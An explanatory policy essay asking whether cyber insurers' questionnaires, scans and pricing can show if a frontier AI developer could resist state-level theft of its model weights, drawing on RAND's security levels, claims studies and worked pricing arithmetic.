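# Can Cyber Insurers Judge Whether an AI Developer Could Withstand a State Attack?

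## Why would anyone ask an insurer about an AI developer's security?

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer attacks and failures. A company pays an insurer a yearly fee, and the insurer agrees to meet some of the costs if, say, criminals lock the company's files or steal its customers' records. Before agreeing, the insurer looks at how well the company protects itself. The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to offer a policy, on what terms and at what price.

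Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A finished model is a set of files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Some governments have good reason to want them. Regulators have trouble finding out how well a developer guards those files, and the developer has an incentive to describe its own security favorably. An underwriter that has examined the developer and risked money on its assessment seems like a more reliable source. How reliable depends on exactly what the underwriter has promised to pay for and who the attacker is.

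### What a cyber policy does

Policies written for fires and floods were poorly suited to computer losses. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, traces the market up to 2005 and describes a series of American lawsuits over whether data is "tangible" property that can suffer "physical" damage. Courts disagreed. Insurers responded with tighter wording and, from 1998, with separate policies against hacking. The first of these paid at most $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year.

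Cyber policies now usually have two parts. First-party cover pays the insured company's own costs, such as restoring systems, replacing income lost during an outage, dealing with extortion and notifying customers. Third-party cover pays for claims that others bring against the company, including its legal defence.

Suppose a company buys a policy with a limit of $10 million and a retention of $500,000. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention is the first part of any loss, which the company bears itself, like the deductible on a car policy. If an attack costs $4 million, the insurer pays $3.5 million. If it costs $30 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the company bears the other $20 million. An exclusion removes a whole kind of loss from the policy. If the policy excludes war and the attack counts as war, the insurer pays nothing.

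In the early 2000s, according to Majuca and colleagues, the premium, or price of a policy, ran from $5,000 to $60,000 for each $1 million of cover. At $10,000 per million, the policy above would bring in $100,000 a year, so one loss at the full limit would use up a year's premiums from a hundred such clients. Insurers can absorb losses like that as long as they hit different clients at different times. Losses from cyberattacks may not be spread out this way, because a single piece of malicious software can hit thousands of companies in a day. Insurers call the risk of many clients having losses at once accumulation risk.

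One way they limit it is reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer covers either an agreed share of the losses or the part above an agreed amount, in return for some of the premium. An insurer that misjudges a client may therefore lose much less than the policy limit.

Lloyd's of London, which comes up constantly in this business, is a market, not an insurance company. Investors put up capital for syndicates, and a managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters. A broker offers a client's risk to syndicates in the market. Typically one syndicate leads by setting the price and terms, and others take percentages of the risk until all of it is covered. Each syndicate is liable only for its own share. The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and sets rules that bind every syndicate, which is how it could require all of them to exclude certain state-backed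 attacks. So if someone reports that "Lloyd's" has insured a developer, it most likely means that one lead underwriter assessed the risk and several others accepted that assessment after doing varying amounts of their own work.

### Why underwriters check

Insurers examine their clients because of adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the riskiest clients tend to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Moral hazard means that clients tend to take less care once someone else will pay for the damage.

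Checks before the policy starts are meant to reduce both adverse selection and moral hazard. The early cyber insurers that Majuca and colleagues studied sent out forms with as many as 250 questions, then reviewed the applicant's premises, hiring procedures and network, and probed it from outside for weaknesses. Underwriters could then sort applicants into risk classes. This addressed adverse selection because a careful company could prove that it was careful and pay less, where otherwise it might have had to settle for partial cover. Moral hazard is harder to address because it concerns what the client does after signing, so insurers also tied discounts to good security and wrote conditions into the contract. One Lloyd's policy of 2002 required the client to keep its security at least as good as on the day the policy began.

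*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds retentions and refusing to insure to the list of tools. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also reports doubters' evidence that some insurers cut prices to win market share, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Scholars agree that insurance sometimes makes clients safer but disagree about how often.

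### What a thief would be after

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the expensive part of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that computing, along with the data and the engineering. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only enough computing power and the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

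For a state, then, theft could replace years of spending. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger motive in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They expect developers to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally to automate AI research. A government that stole such a model could use it to build the next one, and a government that feared a rival's lead might want to sabotage the work.

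The phrase "a state attack" is too vague to test anyone's security against, and RAND's report is useful mainly because it makes the phrase more precise. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, and sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacks that level should stop.

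| Category | Size of the operation | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to thwart most |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely to thwart them |
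| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely to thwart most |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, state resources | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

The categories describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mounts only a handful at OC5. A developer could therefore be reasonably safe from a state's routine operations and still lose its model weights once that state made stealing them a priority. From here on, "top-tier state attackers" means those carrying out OC5 operations.

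The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker than for the levels below it. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes a completely isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts mostly agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed widely about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An insurer, or anyone else, who certifies a company against OC5 therefore has no standard that specialists agree on.

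RAND has since extended the scale without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July, reprints the five attacker definitions from 2024. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and adds a parallel set of levels for protecting research know-how, which can leak in a conversation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a paper from August 2026, still lists the same five tiers.

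The detailed requirements have changed more, at least for the highest level. Thiergart and colleagues keep the OC5 attacker and have drafted specific requirements for SL5, including a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Their task force, which includes security staff from frontier developers, wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. A developer that uses these labels may not have adopted the measures behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that aligns its levels with RAND's "security goals and principles" but explicitly not with the concrete measures.

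### The case for trusting insurers

The idea that insurers can act as private regulators is old. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of fire codes. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities routinely turn model codes like the association's into law.

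*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes the clearest case for applying the idea to AI. Several American proposals would have developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their safety. Weil, a law professor, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which competed for the business of the firms they graded. By contrast, an insurer that carries the developer's liability loses money on claims if it sets the price too low and loses the client if it sets the price too high. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist also argue that insurers profit by measuring risk accurately. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if they are right, though they concede that good risk models for frontier AI are missing.

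None of them claims that a cyber underwriter can tell whether a developer would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Weil wants the law to require liability cover, whereas developers choose whether to buy a cyber policy. He does include security against model theft among the precautions insurers would reward, and he accepts that the premium is "an honest signal only where the insurer's capital is at stake." Extending the argument to weight security and ordinary cyber insurance requires four premises, and each is harder to satisfy when the attacker is OC5.

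Insurers pay when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to judge security against OC5 carefully, but only if four conditions hold. First, the policy has to cover the theft of weights, and no exclusion for war or state-backed attacks can apply. (Merck and its insurers went to court over such an exclusion after the NotPetya attack of 2017.) Second, somebody has to discover the theft while a policy still covers it, and RAND notes that most intruders of this class go unnoticed for years. Third, the insurer has to keep enough of the loss, after reinsurance, for it to matter. Fourth, the insurer's loss has to bear some relation to the harm that worries a regulator. This last condition is a problem because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, the benefits of SL5 security go largely to society and not to the company that pays for it. An insurer of that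 company's own losses would overlook those wider benefits too.

The second premise is that insurers see many firms. A developer knows its own history, while an insurer with thousands of clients can learn which precautions go with fewer claims. An insurer could use such records to judge security against OC5 only if they included correctly identified OC5 operations against targets that resemble a frontier developer, or if it had grounds for thinking that whatever stops criminals also stops states. Eight of the 38 routes to the weights on RAND's list were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which gives a rough idea of the gap between criminals and states.

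Insurers can also inspect a client's security, which most outsiders cannot. Trout, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describes an extensive assessment before a cyber underwriter accepts a client. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the depth depends on the client. In its focus group, 12 professionals in Britain said that a small business might send in only a form, whereas a large one might meet the underwriters and present its security in detail. To judge whether a developer could withstand an OC5 attack, inspectors would have to examine the isolated network, the hardware suppliers, the buildings and the vetting of staff, and they would need to know how intelligence agencies work. The developer would also have to let them in, but under RAND's SL4 benchmark, developers should treat details of their weight security as sensitive.

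The last consideration is independence. The developer does not own the insurer or pay it for a favourable report, but it does pay the premium and can take its business elsewhere. Some of the professionals who spoke to Nurse and colleagues admitted that underwriters will often accept a risk unless it is clearly unacceptable, and put protective measures around it. The premise therefore holds only if the insurer can afford to turn away a famous client, forms its own view of the OC5 threat rather than adopting the developer's, and is a separate company. Large businesses sometimes insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own, and Trout would bar pure captives from any compulsory scheme for frontier AI.

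## What do underwriters' questionnaires and scans measure, and do they predict claims?

Insurers check applicants' security more than they did ten years ago, but underwriting still relies on what applicants report about themselves, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). Insurers also use automated scans and, for bigger clients, interviews. A few studies have compared some of this information with later incidents and claims, and found that it helps predict them, though less than an insurer might hope.

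### From application to quote

A company that wants cyber insurance first describes its own security measures on a security questionnaire, which insurers usually call an application or proposal form. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 of these forms from Britain, the United States and Australia, dated 2016 to 2023. The forms had 26 security questions on average, but some had fewer than five and one had 168. Other questions covered the applicant's industry, finances and size, and the personal data it held.

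American states require many insurers to file their forms and pricing formulas, so outsiders can see how insurers use applicants' answers. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, made from 2007 to 2017, and found 34 different questionnaires. The insurers were most interested in data: how many sensitive records the applicant held, of what kind, and whether it followed the payment card industry's rules. Few asked how the applicant had built its network, and only one asked how much it spent on security. When insurers asked about security policies, they mostly asked whether a policy existed, not what it contained.

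Those priorities make sense for an insurer that expects to pay for cleaning up after a leak of customer records, but they suit a frontier developer badly. The developer's most valuable files contain no card numbers, and their safety depends on the parts of the network that insurers rarely asked about.

After the form, the underwriter may run an external scan, an automated check of the company's internet-facing systems that doesn't require access to its internal network. The scanner finds internet addresses that belong to the company, connects to them and records which software responds. It can then match old versions against lists of known flaws and identify remote-login services that anyone on the internet can reach. The insurance professionals who spoke to Nurse and colleagues named Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, which sell the results as security ratings. These professionals valued the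 scans because they provided information about the client from an independent source.

With larger clients, the underwriter can then follow up with a call, a visit or a meeting with the head of security. One member of the focus group, who trains companies and insurers in cyber risk, thought "the unquantifiable stuff is at least as important as the quantifiable stuff." Underwriters noticed how rigorously people answered and whether they seemed familiar with current technology. A frontier developer would probably get this fuller treatment, so judging the whole process by a 26-question form would be unfair. But an underwriter's impression of a meeting is hard to compare with later claims, and the studies described below did not include that comparison.

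An underwriter who is unhappy with the answers can refuse the application, or can instead raise the price, raise the retention, or lower the cap on one kind of loss, such as ransom payments. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 controls (security measures) that insurers came to treat as minimum requirements after ransomware losses began rising in 2019. Companies that lacked any of them were more likely to be turned down.

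Romanosky and colleagues found 69 pricing formulas in the filings. Nineteen set a flat rate, in a few cases adjusted for a broad hazard group. The other 50 started from a base premium and multiplied it by factors such as industry, limit and past claims, and 39 of those also used security answers. For example, if the base premium is $20,000, the factor for a risky industry is 1.2 and the factor for good security answers is 0.9, the company pays $21,600. In the other 30 of the 69 formulas, security answers did not affect the price.

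The filings also show where the factors came from. Many insurers told the state that they had no credible loss data. Some copied competitors' prices or relied on their underwriters' judgment. One had received no claims in three years. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, such as pension funds, because the limits were similar. Insurers have paid many more cyber claims since then, so the newer evidence is a fairer test of whether insurers can predict claims.

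### What the usual questions are for

The standard questions make most sense as a checklist of defenses against ransomware. In a ransomware attack, criminals enter a network, spread through it, lock the files, often after copying them, and demand payment.

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, and is meant to stop criminals who have bought or guessed a password. On Marsh McLennan's questionnaire, a broker's form that is longer than most insurers' own, the company states whether it requires multi-factor login for all remote access, for all administrator accounts and for its most sensitive systems. *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In*, a trade press article (Hinton, 2026), describes a server that a member of one crew had left open to the internet. SOCRadar, a security company, found the server in September 2026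 and tied its contents to at least 23 organisations in 14 countries. The crew had used AI to write its tools, at a cost of about $7,216, but every break-in that SOCRadar could trace began with a weak or stolen password.

The patching questions deal with published flaws. Attackers can study a software maker's fix to work out what was wrong, then exploit the flaw at companies that are slow to install the fix. Marsh McLennan's clients state whether they aim to fix serious flaws within seven days. Another standard item is endpoint detection, which is software on laptops and servers that looks for signs of an intruder, such as a program that starts encrypting thousands of files. It is useful mainly after an intruder has got in.

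Backups let a victim restore its files without paying a ransom. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared 24 British and American forms with two lists of recommended controls. Fourteen forms had a question about regular automatic backups, but only five had one about practising restoration, and none had one about keeping a backup that is not always reachable from the company's own systems.

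That omission matters because ransomware crews also attack backups. *An Intruder Spent At Least Nine Days Inside Backup Servers* (Hinton, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which attackers broke into three backup servers through flaws that had no fix yet. Nobody noticed them for at least nine days. They held administrator credentials for the wider network, and installing the fix would not have removed the tools they left behind. The company that ran those servers could have truthfully answered "yes" to a question about backups.

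Backups do not help against the theft of model weights, because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place. Each backup is also another copy to guard.

### Do the answers predict claims?

Marsh McLennan could test its questions because it had companies' answers as well as its own records of American claims. It used claims, and formal notices of possible claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question it calculated a "signal strength":

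signal strength = (share of "no" companies with a claim) ÷ (share of "yes" companies with a claim)

If 6% of the companies that answered "no" had a claim and 3% of those that answered "yes" did, the signal strength is 2. At 1, the answer is no help in predicting claims. These are some of the strongest results:

| What a "yes" confirms | Signal strength | Companies answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses software that enforces its chosen settings across its systems | 5.58 | 96% |
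| It manages administrator rights on individual computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 | 35% |
| It runs advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| It aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| It sends its own staff test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| It aims to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan left backups out of the test because it looked only at controls that affect how often attacks succeed, and backups mainly affect how much a successful attack costs.

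The ratio of 5.58 is of limited use to an underwriter because almost every company answered "yes". Suppose 1,000 companies apply and 50 of them later have a claim. With these percentages, the claims would come from about 9 of the 40 companies that answered "no" and about 41 of the 960 that answered "yes". The underwriter could pick out a few bad risks but would learn little about everyone else. Because so few companies answered "no", a few more or fewer claims among them would also change the ratio a lot.

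Marsh McLennan also considered each control separately, and acknowledges that companies tend to adopt them together, so a high figure does not show that the control itself kept attackers out. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly went with a bigger difference in claims than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are worse. This is probably because only well-run security teams fix the second-worst flaws within a week, and those teams do many other things well.

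Multi-factor login was a surprisingly weak predictor of fewer claims. The question about remote access had a signal strength of 1.25. The questions about administrators and sensitive systems had strengths of 0.85 and 0.84, so companies with those protections had slightly more claims, though Marsh McLennan treats a figure below one as no discernible effect. Companies that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a combined figure of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor login works when a company uses it everywhere. That seems right, given how many attackers get in with a password, although companies that use it everywhere are probably more careful in general.

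Insurers had not been concentrating on the strongest predictor. Marsh McLennan found that most of them raised endpoint detection, multi-factor login and control of administrator accounts first. Of Adriko and Nurse's 68 forms, 84% had a question about firewalls but only 69% had one about secure settings. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told an advisory council of the US Department of Labor that after 20 years the field still could not determine objectively which controls work best. A later Marsh McLennan result is more modest than those in the table above. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.

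There is also some evidence for security ratings. Bitsight announced in 2022 that Marsh McLennan had found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's ratings and cyber incidents. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan makes its money from insurance and risk advice. The result is still believable, because a company that leaves outdated software open to the internet is easier to break into. But a statistically significant correlation across thousands of companies can still be a poor guide to any one of them.

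Models can also predict incidents without measuring security. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, combined several public databases of cyber incidents with 527 facts about the affected businesses, including opening hours, licences and customer reviews. They bought these facts from Carpe Data, a company that collects public information about businesses for insurers. Models that used the facts did better than models limited to industry and revenue, and measures of customer reviews were among the useful predictors. The models predicted with reasonable accuracy which types of incident a business would have, but not how many.

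An insurer can reasonably use customer reviews to set prices, just as a car insurer might use a driver's address, but reviews are not good evidence that a company could keep out a spy. The incident databases have a further weakness as evidence of this, because they contain only incidents that somebody discovered and made public. If a thief copied a company's files and nobody noticed, the company would appear to have had no breach.

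### Watching a client after it signs

A questionnaire describes one moment, but some insurers now scan their clients all year. Marsh's *Cyber Protect* page advertises one such arrangement in Asia. The client buys insurance through Marsh, and a company called Resilience monitors the client's internet-facing systems around the clock, at the insurer's expense. Resilience installs nothing and has no access to the internal network. When a scan finds a serious weakness, an analyst checks it and tells the client how to fix it. In one case, after criminals began using a new flaw in a remote-access product, Resilience found 164 additional exposed organisations and contacted them within hours.

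This service is useful and insurers have good reason to pay for it, but it is harder to say how much it reduces losses. Marsh says that clients who fixed the critical weaknesses Resilience reported had 50% fewer losses between 2022 and 2024 than clients who did not. But clients who act on warnings are probably better run, and would have had fewer losses anyway. Hinton (2026) reports in *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance* that clients have fixed 77% of the problems Resilience sent them, but rightly notes that this rate does not measure losses.

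Hinton's larger point is that an outside scan misses phishing emails, stolen passwords in use and intruders who are already inside. He cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which 79% of ransomware attacks across all sectors began with techniques aimed at people's accounts and identities. Resilience catches some of this by searching criminal markets for leaked passwords. But scans are best at finding exposed and outdated software, and most ransomware attackers now seem to get in some other way.

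An episode in the autumn of 2026 showed how slowly attacks turn into claims. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, let attackers run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP is the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. Amazon saw attempts to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out on October 21. The attempts soon numbered in the millions, but by early November insurers had received few claims.

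Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, reports why Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, thought claims had not yet arrived. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it is not. Operating systems randomize where parts of a program sit in memory, so the attacker does not know which addresses to target. Servers also run many different versions of PHP, and an attack tuned to one version fails on others. Henriques thought criminals would need weeks or months to work around these obstacles. They would then still have to steal data or lock files before the victim had a loss to claim for.

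Others expected a shorter wait. The training company OffSec pointed out that researchers had already built attacks that got past the memory shuffling, and that a team at the security firm Wiz had used AI to do in a week what once took experts months. The same flaws can also leak passwords from memory, and an attacker with a password no longer needs the flaws.

Both accounts depend on the attacker eventually doing something the victim will notice. Ransomware crews must reveal themselves to get paid, but a spy who copies files has good reason to stay hidden, so the victim may never file a claim.

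The episode also put more pressure on insurers to look at how fast clients install fixes. According to Moody's, the credit-rating company, the median company it rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws in its systems that attackers are known to be using. The insurer Chubb has a clause that gives clients 45 days to fix a published flaw, after which the client bears a growing share of any resulting loss. This clause encourages clients to take care after signing, but it doesn't apply to the four days before PHP released its fixes.

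### When the answers are wrong

Some applicants give wrong answers without meaning to mislead. Nurse and colleagues give the example of a form with the question "Do you perform penetration tests on a quarterly basis?" A company that commissions these tests, which are attempts to break into its own systems, every month might feel obliged to tick "no". More detailed questions would avoid this, but insurers compete for clients. A claims specialist in the focus group said that too many questions put applicants off, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you."

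Other answers are too favourable, and the best-known case is *Travelers v. International Control Services*. In 2022 International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy and signed a statement that it required multi-factor login for administrators and for remote access. Criminals attacked it with ransomware that May. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor login only to protect its firewall. In July it sued in federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. The company agreed to this in August, so no court decided whether the answer had been a lie or a mistake.

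The threat of losing cover gives applicants a reason to be truthful. But Travelers learned the truth only after an attack, when a claim gave it a reason to check. Insurers have less reason to spend money checking answers before anything goes wrong. If the attackers had quietly copied the manufacturer's designs, Travelers would probably still accept the manufacturer's statement about multi-factor login and count it among its safer clients.

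### From criminals to states

Ransomware crews can get money from thousands of companies, so if a stolen password doesn't work at one, they can move on to another. A company can therefore avoid many attacks by being somewhat harder to break into than the rest. This is why a questionnaire that ranks companies against each other can predict claims fairly well, even if it is a poor measure of how hard any of them is to break into.

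A state that wants a particular model's weights cannot move on in the same way, because perhaps only a handful of companies in the world have what it wants. At OC5, RAND's category for the highest-priority state operations, it can assign a thousand people to the job for several years, and they can look for another way in when one fails. Ranking also works worst among the best-protected companies. Frontier developers presumably answer "yes" to nearly everything in Marsh McLennan's table, so the answers could not distinguish a developer that can stop a criminal gang from one that can stop an intelligence service. Insurers could not easily correct for this from experience, because their claims records contain so few losses from state attacks.

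A state can also use methods that a form or scan would not reveal, most obviously exploiting a flaw that nobody else knows about. A scanner compares software with lists of known flaws, and a company cannot install a fix that does not exist. An intelligence agency that keeps its discoveries secret may have this advantage for years, whereas the people who attacked the PHP and backup servers had it for days.

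Insider theft is another gap in the questionnaires. Only eight of the 24 forms that Woods and colleagues studied had a question about responding to incidents, and none of those eight mentioned insiders. Multi-factor login does little to stop theft by someone who is authorized to log in. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China.

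None of the forms that Woods and colleagues studied had a question that properly covered whether the applicant kept a list of its devices and software, let alone whether anyone had tampered with them. Insurers did ask about suppliers, but some of the questions that Romanosky and colleagues found were about whether the supplier would have to pay for a breach. That protects the insurer's money but not the developer's model weights. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in routine updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Customers who updated promptly, as insurers recommend, were among those who installed the malicious code.

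Finally, a state can wait inside a network for years without being detected. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Insurers ask almost every applicant about past incidents, but a victim that had not found the intruders would have honestly answered "none" at each yearly renewal.

There is good evidence that the basic controls still help against states, whose hackers often use the same easy methods as criminals. In November 2023 the Russian service behind the SolarWinds operation got into Microsoft by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked, on an old test account without multi-factor login. From there the intruders reached the email of senior executives, and later some of Microsoft's source code. Volt Typhoon often entered through known flaws in equipment that its owners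 had not updated. The security firm FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation partly because an alert went off when somebody registered a second phone for an employee's multi-factor login.

This argument is strongest for the routine state operations that RAND classes as OC4. Each has a limited budget, so closing the easy routes could make many of them fail. The argument is weaker for OC5. The Microsoft case shows that a well-equipped service will use a guessed password when it can, but not that the service would have given up if the password had failed. The SolarWinds operation suggests that it had other options.

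An underwriter can learn more from a bad answer than from a good one. A developer that leaves administrator accounts without multi-factor login is exposed to ordinary criminals and therefore to any capable state. If a developer truthfully reports having every control on the form, it has blocked some of the easiest attacks, but the underwriter can't estimate from the form and the scan how much harder the next easiest attack would be.

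## Can losses from state attacks be priced?

To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. Insurers can estimate both for ransomware from past claims. For the theft of model weights by a state, they can cap the cost by contract, but they have very little evidence of how often it happens.

### The pricing formula

Insurers call the yearly rate of claims the frequency and the average cost of a claim the severity. The basic formula is:

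expected loss = frequency × severity

premium = expected loss + expenses + profit + charge for uncertainty

Suppose one company in 50 has a claim each year and the average claim costs the insurer $1 million (these figures are invented). The insurer would then expect to lose $20,000 a year per company. It might add $6,000 for staff and brokers, $2,000 for profit and $4,000 in case its estimates are too low, and charge $32,000.

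Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper for banking and insurance supervisors, list this as the classical method. They caution that the method is likely to understate the risk of many clients having losses at the same time. They distinguish the calculated price from the price clients pay, which also depends on competition and the cost of reinsurance. According to S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, cyber insurance rates have kept falling while losses have become more frequent.

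### What insurers learn from claims

For ordinary attacks, insurers now have plenty of data on the size of losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The claims data came from CyberAcuView, an organisation that large insurers founded to pool such data. Of these claims, 38,181 had a recorded loss. Half of the losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000, and the top 2.5% were above $5 million.

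Bigger companies had bigger losses. The median loss was about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and about $283,000 for those with revenue above $250 million. In the group with higher revenue, the top 2.5% of losses exceeded $22 million.

To set a price, an insurer multiplies frequency by the average loss, not the median. Verizon left out the average so that language models would not spread it, but disclosed that it has seven figures, which makes it at least twelve times the median. A small number of very expensive claims pull the average up, so an insurer with only a few dozen claims could easily set its prices too low because it had not yet seen one of these.

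Verizon sorts losses into four types: money that goes to the attacker, lost business during an outage, the cost of response and recovery, and liability to other people. Lost business appeared in about 10% of claims but made up about 22% of the cost. None of the four includes the value of a secret that a rival has copied, which could be by far the largest part of an AI developer's loss.

The figures also have limits as a measure of ordinary losses:

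- They include only what policies covered, so Verizon calls them a floor.
- Verizon left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible.
- Large companies often stack policies from several insurers, and the record of a claim may show only some of the layers.
- About 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open, and lawsuits can add costs for years.

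The study also counts claims but not insured companies, so an outsider can learn from it how severe claims are but not how frequent. An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate frequency itself.

A single loss can be far outside the usual range. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports a comparison by Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments processor for hospitals and pharmacies, cost about $3.1 billion. Cyberwrite's model estimated a one-in-100-year loss of $231 million for a typical company of that size and sector. Cyberwrite chose its cases because they were severe, so they are poor evidence of how often models fail. But they suggest that insurers should be wary of worst-case estimates based on typical companies, particularly when insuring a frontier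 developer, which is not typical.

### Few recorded events

An insurer can avoid much of the difficulty of estimating severity by setting a limit. Suppose it offers a developer $100 million of cover against the theft of its weights, and assume that any theft would use up the whole limit. The price then depends almost entirely on how likely a theft is. The expected annual loss is $1 million if the yearly chance of theft is 1%, and $10 million if it is 10%.

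How long would insurers need to watch developers to find out the frequency? Here is an illustration, again with invented rates. Call one developer observed for one year a developer-year. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a theft each year, and that thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one developer does not change the chance at another. The chance of seeing no theft in *n* developer-years is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To reject the 5% rate at 95% confidence, insurers need a clean record that would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the rate were true:

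0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59. Six developers supply six developer-years a year, so this would take almost ten years.

That assumes somebody detects every theft. If only 30% are detected, the yearly chance of a *detected* theft is 5% × 30% = 1.5%. The condition becomes 0.985ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so insurers need 199 developer-years without a detected theft. The table also shows how many are needed to rule out a rate of 1%.

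| Yearly chance of theft to rule out | Share of thefts detected | Clean developer-years needed | Time needed with six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 | about 10 years |
| 5% | 30% | 199 | about 33 years |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | about 50 years |
| 1% | 30% | 998 | about 166 years |

The assumptions are generous to the insurer. The rate of theft has to stay the same over 33 years, but most companies did not have a website that long ago. Thefts also may not be independent. If all six developers use the same software and a state finds a flaw in it, the state might steal from all of them in the same month, so six clean records from one year are weaker evidence than six independent records would be. Nobody knows whether 30% of thefts are detected, because calculating that share requires a count of the undetected ones.

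Two or three discovered thefts within a few years would give insurers good evidence that the theft rate is not tiny. A record with no discovered thefts is much weaker evidence that the rate is low. If six developers each had a 5% chance of a theft per year, and 30% of thefts were detected, there would still be a 91% chance of no detected theft at any of them in a given year.

An insurer that cannot tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance can still quote a price by adding a large charge for uncertainty. But charging as if the chance were 10% would lead to adverse selection. A developer that believes its own chance is 1% will think the policy costs ten times too much and will probably not buy it, while one that privately doubts its security will find the price more attractive.

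### Espionage that causes no claim

Undetected thefts also make the price understate the risk of theft. In the example with the $100 million limit, a 5% chance of theft means an expected loss of $5 million if every theft leads to a claim. If the developer detects only 30% of thefts, the insurer expects to pay $1.5 million. A price based on $1.5 million would correctly reflect the insurer's own losses, but anyone who used it to estimate the chance of theft would get 1.5% instead of 5%.

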